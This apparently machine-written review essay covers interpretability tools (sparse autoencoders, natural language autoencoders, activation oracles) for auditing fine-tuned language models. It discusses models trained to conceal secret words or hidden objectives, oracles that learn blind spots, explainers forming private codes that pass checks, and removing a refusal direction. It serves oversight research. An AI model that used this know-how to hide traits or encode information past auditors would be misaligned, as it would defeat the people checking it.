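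Hiding the first feature exposes the mistake, because the output stays at 0.9 when the scores imply a fall to about 0.65. Masks can be checked in a similar way, by running the Deletion and Insertion tests on f′ and comparing the results with those of a slow method on the same images. The comparison is necessary because f′ may simply be more sensitive to missing pixels than f was. MDA would need less than 12 minutes for 50 images. The sample should include the kind of input the update was meant to affect, since 50 random photographs might not include any sunglasses.

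### Sparse autoencoders on fine-tuned models

Developers usually make a chat model by taking a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and fine-tuning it to follow instructions. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether an SAE trained on one version works on the other. They replaced activations in a middle layer of the chat version of Mistral-7B with the base SAE's reconstructions. The model then predicted text almost exactly as well as it did with an SAE trained on the chat version, although the base SAE activated more features. Results for a small Qwen model were similar.

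The main comparison left out activation vectors of unusual length, which the SAEs reconstructed very badly. These made up less than 1 percent of the total and came mostly from newlines and the special token at the start of a text, but the errors spread to later tokens. Training the base SAE on the chat model's activations for 5 million more tokens fixed the problem, and it then matched an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. Kissane and colleagues did not check whether the retrained SAE's features were as easy to interpret.

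Transfer failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, probably because fine-tuning had changed its weights more than usual. Describing an update as "base to chat" therefore doesn't reliably indicate its size.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six newer models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths in each. Switching from ordinary text to chat conversations increased the base SAEs' share of unexplained variance by about 5 percent, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3 percent. Most of the loss therefore came from the unfamiliar text. The Qwen models showed hardly any loss, perhaps because their base versions had already trained on many conversations.

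An SAE can reconstruct a changed model's activations well even if its features no longer have the same role. Galichin and colleagues ran both versions of each model on the same text and picked out the roughly one in seven tokens where the two activations differed most. Each SAE used 100 features per activation, and on these tokens only about 18 to 67 of them were the same for both versions, depending on the model and layer. The SAE still captured much of what was new in the chat model's activation, but used other features from its old dictionary to do so.

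Some of this turnover could be arbitrary, since small changes in the activations may change which features an encoder uses. A test of how Gemma-2-2B refuses harmful requests suggests that some of the turnover matters. Earlier work had found a single direction in the chat model's activations that controls refusal. Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild this direction from the 64 SAE features that were most specific to harmful requests. They chose the features once from the chat model's activations and once from the base model's, and only five features were in both sets. When they removed the direction rebuilt from the chat set, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from about 100 percent to about 10 percent. With the base set, it fell only to about 70 percent.

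The base model received the requests in a different format, which may explain some of the difference between the two sets. The rebuilt direction was also only moderately similar to the real one (0.51), so the old dictionary may lack part of what refusal requires. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who keeps the old labels, because a label written from the base model's activity may describe a feature accurately without showing that the chat model uses it to refuse.

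An old SAE therefore needs two tests. The first measures its FVE on the new model's activations, which shows whether the dictionary still covers them. The second checks the old labels against the new model's activity, which shows whether the features still respond to the same things. If only the second test fails, relabeling the features may be enough, and it takes much less computation than training a new SAE.

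### Natural language autoencoders on fine-tuned models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they say they did not study this carefully. They usually train their Claude NLAs on an early version from the later stages of training, and these NLAs also seem to work on the base model and other versions derived from it.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide measurements. They took the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models and applied them to 20 lightly fine-tuned versions of each, all of which had learned to conceal a secret word. They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations:

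shift = ‖h′ − h‖² / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ],

where h and h′ are the old and new models' activations at the same token, and h̄ is the old model's average. All of them are scaled to a standard length. A shift of 1 means that fine-tuning moved the activation about as far as the old model's activations typically lie from their average. The table shows the median shift and the average change in FVE, for prompts that demand the secret word and for unrelated sentences.

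| Target model | Shift, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE | Shift, unrelated sentences | Change in FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | 0.088 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | 0.097 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | 0.101 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | 0.177 | −0.075 |

For three of the four models, the old NLA rebuilds the new activations at least about as well as the old ones. Any improvement is surprising because the NLA never trained on the new versions, but their activations may be less varied and therefore easier to rebuild. For Llama, the old NLA rebuilds activations much less accurately on secret-word prompts, and a test on unrelated sentences would have missed most of this decline.

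Heavy retraining did much more damage. Qwen2.5-Coder comes from the same base model as Qwen2.5-7B but was then trained on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. The old NLA reconstructed its activations so poorly that Blasi Núñez and colleagues call the NLA unusable on that model. Lightly fine-tuning a Qwen model to sound more human caused no significant change.

They suggest measuring the shift before reusing an NLA. This takes only a few runs of both versions of the target model and doesn't involve the explainer, so it also works for activation oracles, which have no reconstructor to test. However, the shift is only a rough guide to how much FVE will be lost. Gemma-3-27B had a shift of more than half and lost little, while Llama lost almost three times as much FVE per unit of shift as any other model.

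### A model from another family

An explainer moved to another model family will fail obviously if the new model's activations are the wrong length. If the lengths match, the explainer will run, but the numbers in the activations will have a different meaning from those it was trained on.

Li and colleagues tested whether training can bridge this gap. They trained Ministral-8B as a verbalizer on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, then asked it the factual questions described in the previous section. On the currency questions, the Ministral verbalizer had an accuracy of 0.00, compared with 0.79 for a verbalizer built from Llama itself. Ministral's best score on the six kinds of question was 0.20, for athletes' sports, where the Llama verbalizer scored 0.84. The Ministral test used activations from a single layer, but that hardly explains the difference in accuracy, since the Llama verbalizer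 scored 0.78 on currencies with the same layer.

The Ministral verbalizer had trained on the right model's activations, so it was not a stale explainer. The result suggests that an explainer has a large advantage when it starts as a copy of its target, and that switching to another model family removes this advantage. But the result covers only one pair of models and one training recipe, and a trained conversion between activations did help Llama-3.1-70B explain a smaller Llama model.

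SAEs may be easier to transfer between models, since their features are directions in activation space. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* uses a learned matrix and constant to convert the weights of an SAE trained on a small language model into weights for a larger one. Starting from the converted SAE can halve the computation needed to train one for the larger model.

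### Retraining can create a blind spot

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an activation oracle on the updated model, the obvious remedy for a stale explainer, can make it worse at finding what the update added.

They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play the Taboo game with one of five secret words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". Cooperative versions gave hints without naming the word, and strict versions refused to reveal anything. They then trained a separate oracle on each version's activations, and another on the original Qwen's. All the oracles were trained on the same questions and answers, so they differed only in which model had supplied the activations. In the test, each oracle received activations from a model's response and had to name the secret word.

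The table shows results for cooperative models fine-tuned only on the game. Close answers include related words, such as "tree" for "leaf".

| Oracle trained on | Exact word | Exact word or close answer |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| Models hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Oracles trained on any of the altered models did 23 points worse. Training on a model with the same secret lowered scores by another 36 points. On strict models, all the oracles did worse and differed less from each other, but the matching oracle still had no reliable advantage.

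In another test, Bersia and Gaintseva separated the oracle's training from the model being examined. They fine-tuned a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon" and measured the probability each oracle gave to the two words. These are the results when the model was giving hints.

| Oracle trained on | Probability of "leaf" | Probability of "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| Model hiding "leaf" | 0.011 | 0.239 |
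| Model hiding "moon" | 0.069 | 0.143 |
| Model hiding "leaf", half of its data ordinary chat | 0.043 | 0.329 |
| Model hiding "moon", half of its data ordinary chat | 0.072 | 0.262 |

Every oracle received the same activations, but each did worst, relative to the original oracle, on the word hidden by the model it was trained on. The effect was weaker when half of that model's fine-tuning data was ordinary chat.

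### Was the word still inside the oracle?

An oracle could fail to name the secret word because it never extracts the word from the activations, or because it extracts the word but doesn't output it. Bersia and Gaintseva trained linear probes on the oracles' own activations near the last layer. When the target model had given a hint, the probes identified the word about 93 percent of the time in the retrained oracles and 94 percent in the original oracle, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

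These figures probably overstate how clearly the oracles represent the word. The probes were trained and tested on activations from the same ten target models, so a probe could succeed by identifying the model instead of the word. Bersia and Gaintseva raise this problem for similar probes on the target models' activations. Reassuringly, those probes also worked on versions they weren't trained on that had the same secret, but Bersia and Gaintseva did not run this check on the oracles' activations.

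Undoing part of the oracle's training gives better evidence. An oracle is a copy of Qwen with added weights in each of its 36 layers. Removing the added weights from six layers just past the middle made the right word 1.5 to 3 times as likely for each of the five secrets. For "flag", the probability rose from 0.25 to 0.73. The information must have reached those layers, and the training there must have kept it from affecting the answer. Removing the added weights from the first six layers left the oracle unable to answer, so the improvement isn't a general effect of removing weights. Each figure comes from only 20 responses.

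The oracles' outputs gave little sign that anything was wrong. In one setting, the oracle trained on the "moon" model assigned an average probability of 0.85 to its top guess and almost none to "moon". Its confidence was slightly higher than the original oracle's.

A plausible cause is that the secret leaves a trace in nearly all of the altered model's activations, even when the text is about something else. The oracle's training questions are unrelated to the secret, so a trace of "leaf" never helps it answer them and can cause mistakes. Training would then teach the oracle to ignore the trace. This explanation fits the weaker effect for models that had also trained on ordinary chat, but the experiments do not test it directly.

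It's also unclear how general the problem is. The study covers one model of modest size and five planted words, and it adds activations at the oracle's layer 18, while Karvonen and colleagues add them after the second layer. Training on an altered model doesn't always cause a blind spot, either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA on the model with the hidden objective, and the NLA's descriptions generally mentioned reward-model bias more often as training went on. But a real update could well resemble the Taboo case, because a trait that influences everything a model does would be present in most of its activations.

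### Explaining the difference between versions

A third option is to explain what the update changed. The simplest way is to keep an old SAE unchanged and apply it to both versions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o, then used it to encode conversations with versions that had been trained further. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful content can make it misbehave much more broadly, which is called emergent misalignment. According to Galichin and colleagues' summary of the findings, features for a "misaligned persona" already existed in the base model, and the harmful fine-tuning made them stronger.

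A dictionary learned from the old model can't show a concept that is entirely new. A crosscoder (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*) learns a single dictionary for both versions of the model, in which each concept can have a direction in each version. If a concept has a direction only in the new version, fine-tuning appears to have added it.

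A crosscoder's sparsity penalty can make a concept that both models share look new in the updated model. Suppose the concept has strength s in the old model, and the crosscoder represents it there with strength d, at a loss of (s − d)² + λd, where λ is the weight of the penalty. The loss is lowest at d = s − λ/2, or at d = 0 if s is below λ/2. A concept with strength below λ/2 in the old model would therefore seem to be missing from it, even though the update only made the concept stronger.

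Verbalizers can directly describe the difference between the old and new models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran both models on the same prompt, subtracted one activation from the other and gave the result to the old NLA's verbalizer. The NLA had trained only on whole activations, so they first tested it on word analogies. For example, given the activation for "king" minus "man" plus "woman", the verbalizer's description should mention "queen". The descriptions named the right word 80 to 87 percent of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

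On the models with secret words, descriptions of the difference named the secret for most versions. They worked best at tokens before the user's prompt, such as those marking the start of a message. The activations there are the same for every prompt, so an auditor can look for the secret without knowing what to ask and without the new model writing anything. Subtraction complements retraining because a retrained oracle can easily ignore a trace that is always present, while subtracting the old model's activation leaves that trace behind.

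Some words came up regardless of the secret. The NLA's explanations included "book" for nearly all versions, so its success with the "book" model proves little. Rewarding the verbalizer for naming the secrets of six other models raised its success on new models from 9.2 to 35.8 percent for Qwen, averaged over all token positions. For Gemma-3-12B, it rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent.

Emergent misalignment was harder to detect. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used three existing versions of Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. An AI agent used each tool's output to work out what the fine-tuning had done and received a grade from 1 to 5.

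| Information about the difference | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| No tool, but up to five prompts to both models | 1.80 |

The Activation Difference Lens needs no training. It combines a Patchscopes-style reading of the activation difference with two simpler techniques, one of which is to add the difference to the model's activations and read the text the model then writes. The NLA did worse partly because its descriptions tend to start with a text's style, such as "blog-style article", and mention the subject only in passing.

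### Choosing what to do after an update

After light fine-tuning of the target model, it makes sense to keep the old explainer at first, since this requires no retraining and the original oracle performed best in the Taboo experiments. An unchanged reconstruction score on ordinary text is not enough to justify keeping it. The tests should use prompts related to the purpose of the update and include questions with known answers, because an explanation can be fluent even when it is wrong.

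Heavy retraining or a switch to a new model family calls for a new explainer. If the explainer is a verbalizer, it should preferably start as a copy of the new model. Bersia and Gaintseva trained an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model in about 18 hours on one GPU, so training is practical at that size. Testing the new explainer is harder, because questions about ordinary text won't reveal whether it misses something the update added. A better test is to fine-tune a copy of the updated model to hide a known fact, train a second oracle on that copy in the same way, and see whether it can find the fact. If the old oracle still works at all, another useful check is to run it alongside the new one and investigate where they disagree.

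Explaining the difference requires access to the old version, which outside auditors may not have. It also misses problems that both versions share. The explanation applies only to one pair of versions, so auditors have to compute a new difference after every update and confirm that the explainer can still interpret it. They can apply the same explainer to other fine-tuned versions to see which of its statements are specific to this update, and to a version with a known, harmless change to see whether it can detect a change at all.

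## Does explaining one network with another only move the problem?

Checking a new explainer against an old one means testing one opaque network with another. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, raise a general form of this worry about medical AI. Suppose a black-box program classifies skin cancers, and a second program shows how a mole's size, shape and color led to each result. The second program may be as opaque as the first and may leave out variables that affected the diagnosis, even if its display looks convincing. A physician would have to show that the second program is transparent before relying on it, so the problem has only "shifted".

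Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. People should trust a network's output only if they can explain how the network produced it.
2. The target model is opaque, so they need an explainer.
3. The explainer is opaque too.
4. Trusting an explanation requires trusting the explainer that produced it.

The explainer therefore needs its own explainer, which needs another, without end. Philosophers who compare algorithms with scientific instruments reject premise 1, that trust requires understanding. Researchers who favor simple explainers reject premise 3, that every explainer is opaque. Those who test explanations on the target model reject premise 4, that an explanation is only as good as its source. Building target models that people can read would make premise 2 false.

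### Trusting an instrument without understanding it

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends this kind of trust for computer simulations. A long simulation has far more steps than anyone could check, so nobody could trust its results if trust required checking every step. The paper instead proposes computational reliabilism, which adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso makes another good cup likely only if the machine is reliable.

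Evidence of reliability can come from comparisons with known solutions and measurements, agreement between differently built models, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgment. Explainers have a counterpart to each, such as synthetic data with known concepts, SAEs trained from different seeds, past audits, and radiologists' rankings of masks. In medicine, the case for reliabilism rests partly on consistency. As Grote (2023) describes the argument in *The Allure of Simplicity*, machine-learning models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions, which means accepting some opacity.

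Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, compares a reliable algorithm to a microscope. People trust microscopes partly because they are built and calibrated using known laws of optics, even if the person looking through the lens doesn't know those laws. No comparable theory explains why a verbalizer's text should match an activation, so the comparison supports less than it seems to, and trust in a verbalizer has to rest almost entirely on tests. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, doubts that existing accounts of trust among scientists extend to opaque AI at all.

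The tests also have to measure the right thing. Durán discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to separate photographs of convicted or wanted people from photographs of others. It reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. That difference is no reason to believe that a face can show whether someone is a criminal. An NLA's reconstruction score is open to the same objection, since a description can identify an activation without describing it correctly.

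The regress can also return in another form, because the tests themselves have to be reliable. Durán and Formanek give the example of a simulation of housing segregation that starts from random positions. If the random-number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the result. They require each source of reliability to be reliable in turn, and they admit they can't say where the chain ends. For explainers, it can often end with the target model itself, because an auditor can test whether an explanation predicts the model's behavior by changing something and running the model.

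### What editing an explanation can show

NLAs make such a test fairly easy, because the reconstructor can turn an edited description into a change in the activation. Write h for the activation, d for its description, d′ for the edited description and R for the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compute

Δ = R(d′) − R(d)

and let the target model continue from

h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. Subtracting the two reconstructions removes most of the error they have in common.

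In the rabbit and mouse test, they applied Δ only at the line break. With α at 0.5 or more, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit". But only about half the attempts worked as intended, and some of the new lines were strange, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat".

In a stricter version of the test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, and Opus's behavior did not change. The same replacement consistently made Claude Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse", with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had located the plan. The failure with Opus may therefore be due to the choice of layer or to details the reconstruction lost.

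In the test with odd and even numbers, the edit turned a reward into a penalty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues averaged the change over five descriptions and applied it at the end of the tag containing the reward formula. Opus then gave more odd numbers, and all its answers were still numbers. But the original behavior was fragile, since changing the size of the reward in the prompt also greatly changed how often Opus gave even numbers.

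Such tests show that the activation affects the choice, but not what the activation represents. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the added vector may work like an extra line in the prompt that announces a penalty. A belief about rewards, a record of the instructions and a leaning toward certain answers could all respond to that vector in the same way. The evidence that NLAs detect suspicion of being tested has a similar gap. More realistic prompts reduce the signs of suspicion, but they would also reduce the activity of a feature that only tracks how artificial a prompt looks.

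The tests also provide more evidence about the reconstructor than about the verbalizer. Δ depends only on how the reconstructor responds to two texts, so a person could write both texts by hand and perhaps get much the same effect. A useful control would add the same Δ at a token whose description doesn't mention a reward. If Opus's answers changed just as much, the experiment would provide little evidence that the verbalizer had read the original activation correctly.

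### Simpler explainers have less room to invent

An SAE's encoder is much simpler than the model it explains. For an activation with 2,304 numbers, each feature's score is w · a + b, a weighted sum with 2,304 weights and one constant, so anyone can calculate how much each number contributed. A verbalizer for the same model has billions of weights and writes hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given statement, and that the verbalizer could describe structure that isn't there.

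Unlike a verbalizer, an SAE that activates a feature for "United States" cannot infer the country's currency from it. But an SAE can capture only what its dictionary covers and its one-step encoder can detect. A verbalizer may be able to use information that the activation stores in a more complicated form.

A verbalizer's own knowledge can also be useful. In the auditing game, it helped the NLA name the reward-model bias that the SAE had missed. But the same knowledge allows a verbalizer to make things up, so removing it would probably lead to fewer correct findings as well as fewer fabrications.

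An SAE's linear encoder makes the measurement easy to follow, but interpreting it can still depend on an opaque network, because people usually use a language model to label the features. Šekrst and Geld point out that a label can predict when a feature is active by describing something that merely tends to occur with it, and such a label may fail on different data.

### Explaining a replacement in place of the target

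Some researchers train a more readable network to imitate the target model and then study the imitation's circuits. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers replaced the model with a cross-layer transcoder, an imitation built so that its individual components are visible. An attribution graph showed a feature for Texas becoming active before the answer "Austin".

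At that point, the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin was only a hypothesis about the replacement. The researchers then suppressed the Texas feature, put one for California in its place and ran the original model, which answered "Sacramento". If the replacement had misrepresented the original's computation, the predicted change would probably not have appeared. The test still relies on the replacement to define the Texas feature, and making such a graph takes a lot of human work for each prompt.

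Matching outputs are weak evidence that two models work the same way, unless the explanation is also tested by intervening on the original model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from criminal justice. COMPAS is a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simpler model to its scores, found that the simpler model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in such data, so a model can reproduce COMPAS's scores by using race even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history.

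### Can a check catch a private code?

If people can check an explanation directly, they don't need to trust the explainer. But the check has to be independent, and the reconstructor in an NLA is trained together with the verbalizer whose text it scores, so the two could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one when they paraphrased, shuffled or translated the descriptions. Summarizing the descriptions or removing their contradictions made the reconstructions substantially worse, but this result is hard to interpret because those changes also remove information.

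In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) made a wider range of changes to descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A reconstruction scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it is no closer to the right activation than to an unrelated one.

| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Blank out function words, such as "the" | 0.72 |
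| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 |
| Blank out content words | 0.04 |

The score depends mainly on the words that carry the meaning, which is evidence against a code based on exact wording or punctuation. But a code can also be based on meaning. If a verbalizer and a reconstructor both use "market" to stand for "forest", the code still works after someone changes "market" to "bazaar" or translates it into French.

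Dingeto found codes of this kind in small models trained on artificial stories. Each story followed a template with slots for a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation came from between the third and fourth slots, so its true content was known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The description said she was at a market with a mirror and would go on to paint, yet it scored 0.94.

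Dingeto changed one claim at a time to see what the score depended on. Replacing "market" lowered the score by 0.10, replacing "mirror" by 0.11, and replacing the correct name by only 0.01. The largest drop, 0.14, came from replacing "paint", although painting appeared only later in the story, so the activation could not have contained it. The verbalizer was using false statements to pass on other information about the activation.

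Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. Dingeto exposed them by swapping in a reconstructor that had never trained on that verbalizer's output. In the slots that carried codes, the share of claims on which the reconstruction depended fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor was not worse in general. Swapping the reconstructor is a better test for private codes than paraphrasing, because a code based on meanings survives a paraphrase but is unlikely to work with a reconstructor that never learned it.

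The results from small models don't show that large NLAs use the same kind of code. Of 1,517 specific claims tested in the released Qwen NLA, only about 2 percent lowered the score by more than 0.05 when changed. Dingeto treats that figure as a lower bound because the test often misses real effects, but the result is little evidence that the reconstructor relies heavily on false details. It seems to rely on the general topic instead.

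That is a problem for a check that Šekrst and Geld propose, which is to edit a claim about what an activation does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the claim stays unverified. If it does, the difference between the two reconstructions can be used to steer the target model, as in the rabbit test. If claims about an activation's role behave like the specific claims in the Qwen experiment, nearly all of them would fail at the first step, whether true or false.

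### Errors that a copy shares with its target

An independently trained reconstructor can still make the same mistakes as the verbalizer if both started as copies of the target model. Suppose the target wrongly associates a Korean chronicle with every text about Korean history. A verbalizer copied from it may mention the chronicle even when the text doesn't, and the reconstructor may use that mention to reconstruct the activation more accurately. The description then scores well because both copies share the target's wrong association.

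The copy may also share its target's blind spots. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behavior can't describe the trigger, even though other methods can detect it in the activations. The Taboo experiments with retrained oracles suggest that training can also make an oracle ignore a trait. The copy probably also inherits the way its target talks about itself. Šekrst and Geld note that language models learn to describe themselves during training, so a verbalizer may use the language of beliefs and intentions because its target learned to, not because of anything in the activation.

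Using a different model family would avoid some shared errors, but the Ministral verbalizer's poor results suggest that this can greatly reduce accuracy. It seems better to keep the copy of the target as the explainer and check it by other means, such as linear probes, SAE features, training data and the target's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong general agreement between NLA descriptions and SAE features, but it was hard to measure precisely because the descriptions were often more specific than the features could confirm.

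A check also becomes less useful once an explainer trains on it. Dingeto rewarded the Qwen verbalizer for making claims that affected the reconstruction. The reward rose, but the individual claims did not improve on a separate test. The verbalizer had mostly merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

### Making the target model readable

Rudin would avoid the regress by not using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. Explaining one opaque model with another gives people two models to troubleshoot. An explainer that agrees with the target 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user may not know which cases those are. Rudin argues that "explanations must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful one would be identical to the original model and could replace it.

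The argument works well against explanations that stand in for a whole model, such as ProPublica's, but it is less convincing against explanations of particular facts. The claim that Gemma relied on the names of a function's inputs can be true even though it leaves out almost everything about Gemma. Rudin is right, though, that some explanations leave out too much to be useful. In one example, the highlighted regions of a photograph looked nearly the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

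The alternative works where a simple model is accurate enough. Rudin reports that a list of three rules predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which leaves more room for clerical errors. If each of 130 answers has a 1 percent chance of being entered wrong, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

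Durán and Jongsma object that insisting on interpretable algorithms may defeat the purpose of using AI. This is a weak objection to replacing COMPAS, which is no more accurate than an interpretable replacement. It is stronger for language models, because Rudin's best evidence concerns tables of data with meaningful columns and doesn't suggest that a short list of rules could write software or hold a conversation.

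RECAP, the method that Dingeto proposes, is a compromise that keeps the large network but trains it to make chosen information easy to read. During training, small linear predictors try to recover this information from the model's activations, and their errors count toward the model's own loss:

total loss = text-prediction loss + w × loss of the linear predictors.

The weight w determines how much text prediction can worsen in order to make the information readable. In the artificial stories, the chosen facts became fully readable and text prediction barely worsened. New verbalizers then described those facts almost perfectly, and no private codes appeared in any of the five runs.

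The results were more limited on Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. With 64 chosen words, new linear probes detected whether a word had occurred nearby with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. The text-prediction loss rose by 0.010, which was within the margin of error and lowers the probability of the right next token by about 1 percent on average. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20, which lowers that probability by about 13 to 18 percent. The verbalizer's statements about the chosen words were true 44 percent of the time, up from 6 percent, so the probes were still more reliable.

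In the RECAP model, the probes were also much more reliable than the reconstruction score when false words were chosen to score well. Dingeto replaced true words in descriptions with whichever false word gave the best reconstruction score, which removed about 87 percent of the penalty for a random false word. The probes still separated true words from false ones with an AUC of 0.95. In the ordinary model, they did no better than chance.

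But RECAP helps only with information chosen in advance, and it gave no advantage for words outside the chosen set. It also has to continue during later training, because 250 steps of ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the improvement. Altering the activations at the layer in question barely changed the model's behavior, so information can be readable there without being used. RECAP could therefore help to monitor a known risk, but it is a poor way to discover an unexpected motive.

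### When the problem shrinks

Checking an explainer's claim can be much easier than producing it, so people can often judge whether to trust the claim without understanding the explainer or building an endless series of others to explain it. Suppose one in ten of an explainer's claims is true, and a check passes 80 percent of the true claims and 5 percent of the false ones. Of the claims that pass, 64 percent are true. If claims must also pass a second check that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, the figure rises to 97 percent.

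A check that shares the explainer's errors is much less useful. If it passes 60 percent of the false claims, only about 13 percent of the claims that pass are true, hardly more than before the check. A high reconstruction score from a jointly trained partner, or agreement between two copies of the same model, may be a check of this kind, in which case it only moves the trust problem to another network.

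Anyone with access to the target model can usually check masks and Shapley values well by hiding the relevant parts of the input and looking at the output. Claims that a model used a certain cue, or learned something from faulty training data, can also be tested without the explainer. In these cases, the remaining problems are the work of testing and the reliability of the tests.

The problem mostly remains for claims that a model is hiding a goal or privately suspects a test. Šekrst and Geld observe that the advice to confirm an NLA's hypotheses by other methods is hardest to follow in the cases that motivate using NLAs, because a real model comes with no record of its true goals or suspicions. They propose that auditors report how often the explainer's checkable claims are false and assume that its other claims are wrong at least as often. This is a sensible precaution, but the two error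 rates may be unrelated. Until such a claim predicts something an auditor can observe, it is only a reason to investigate the model further.
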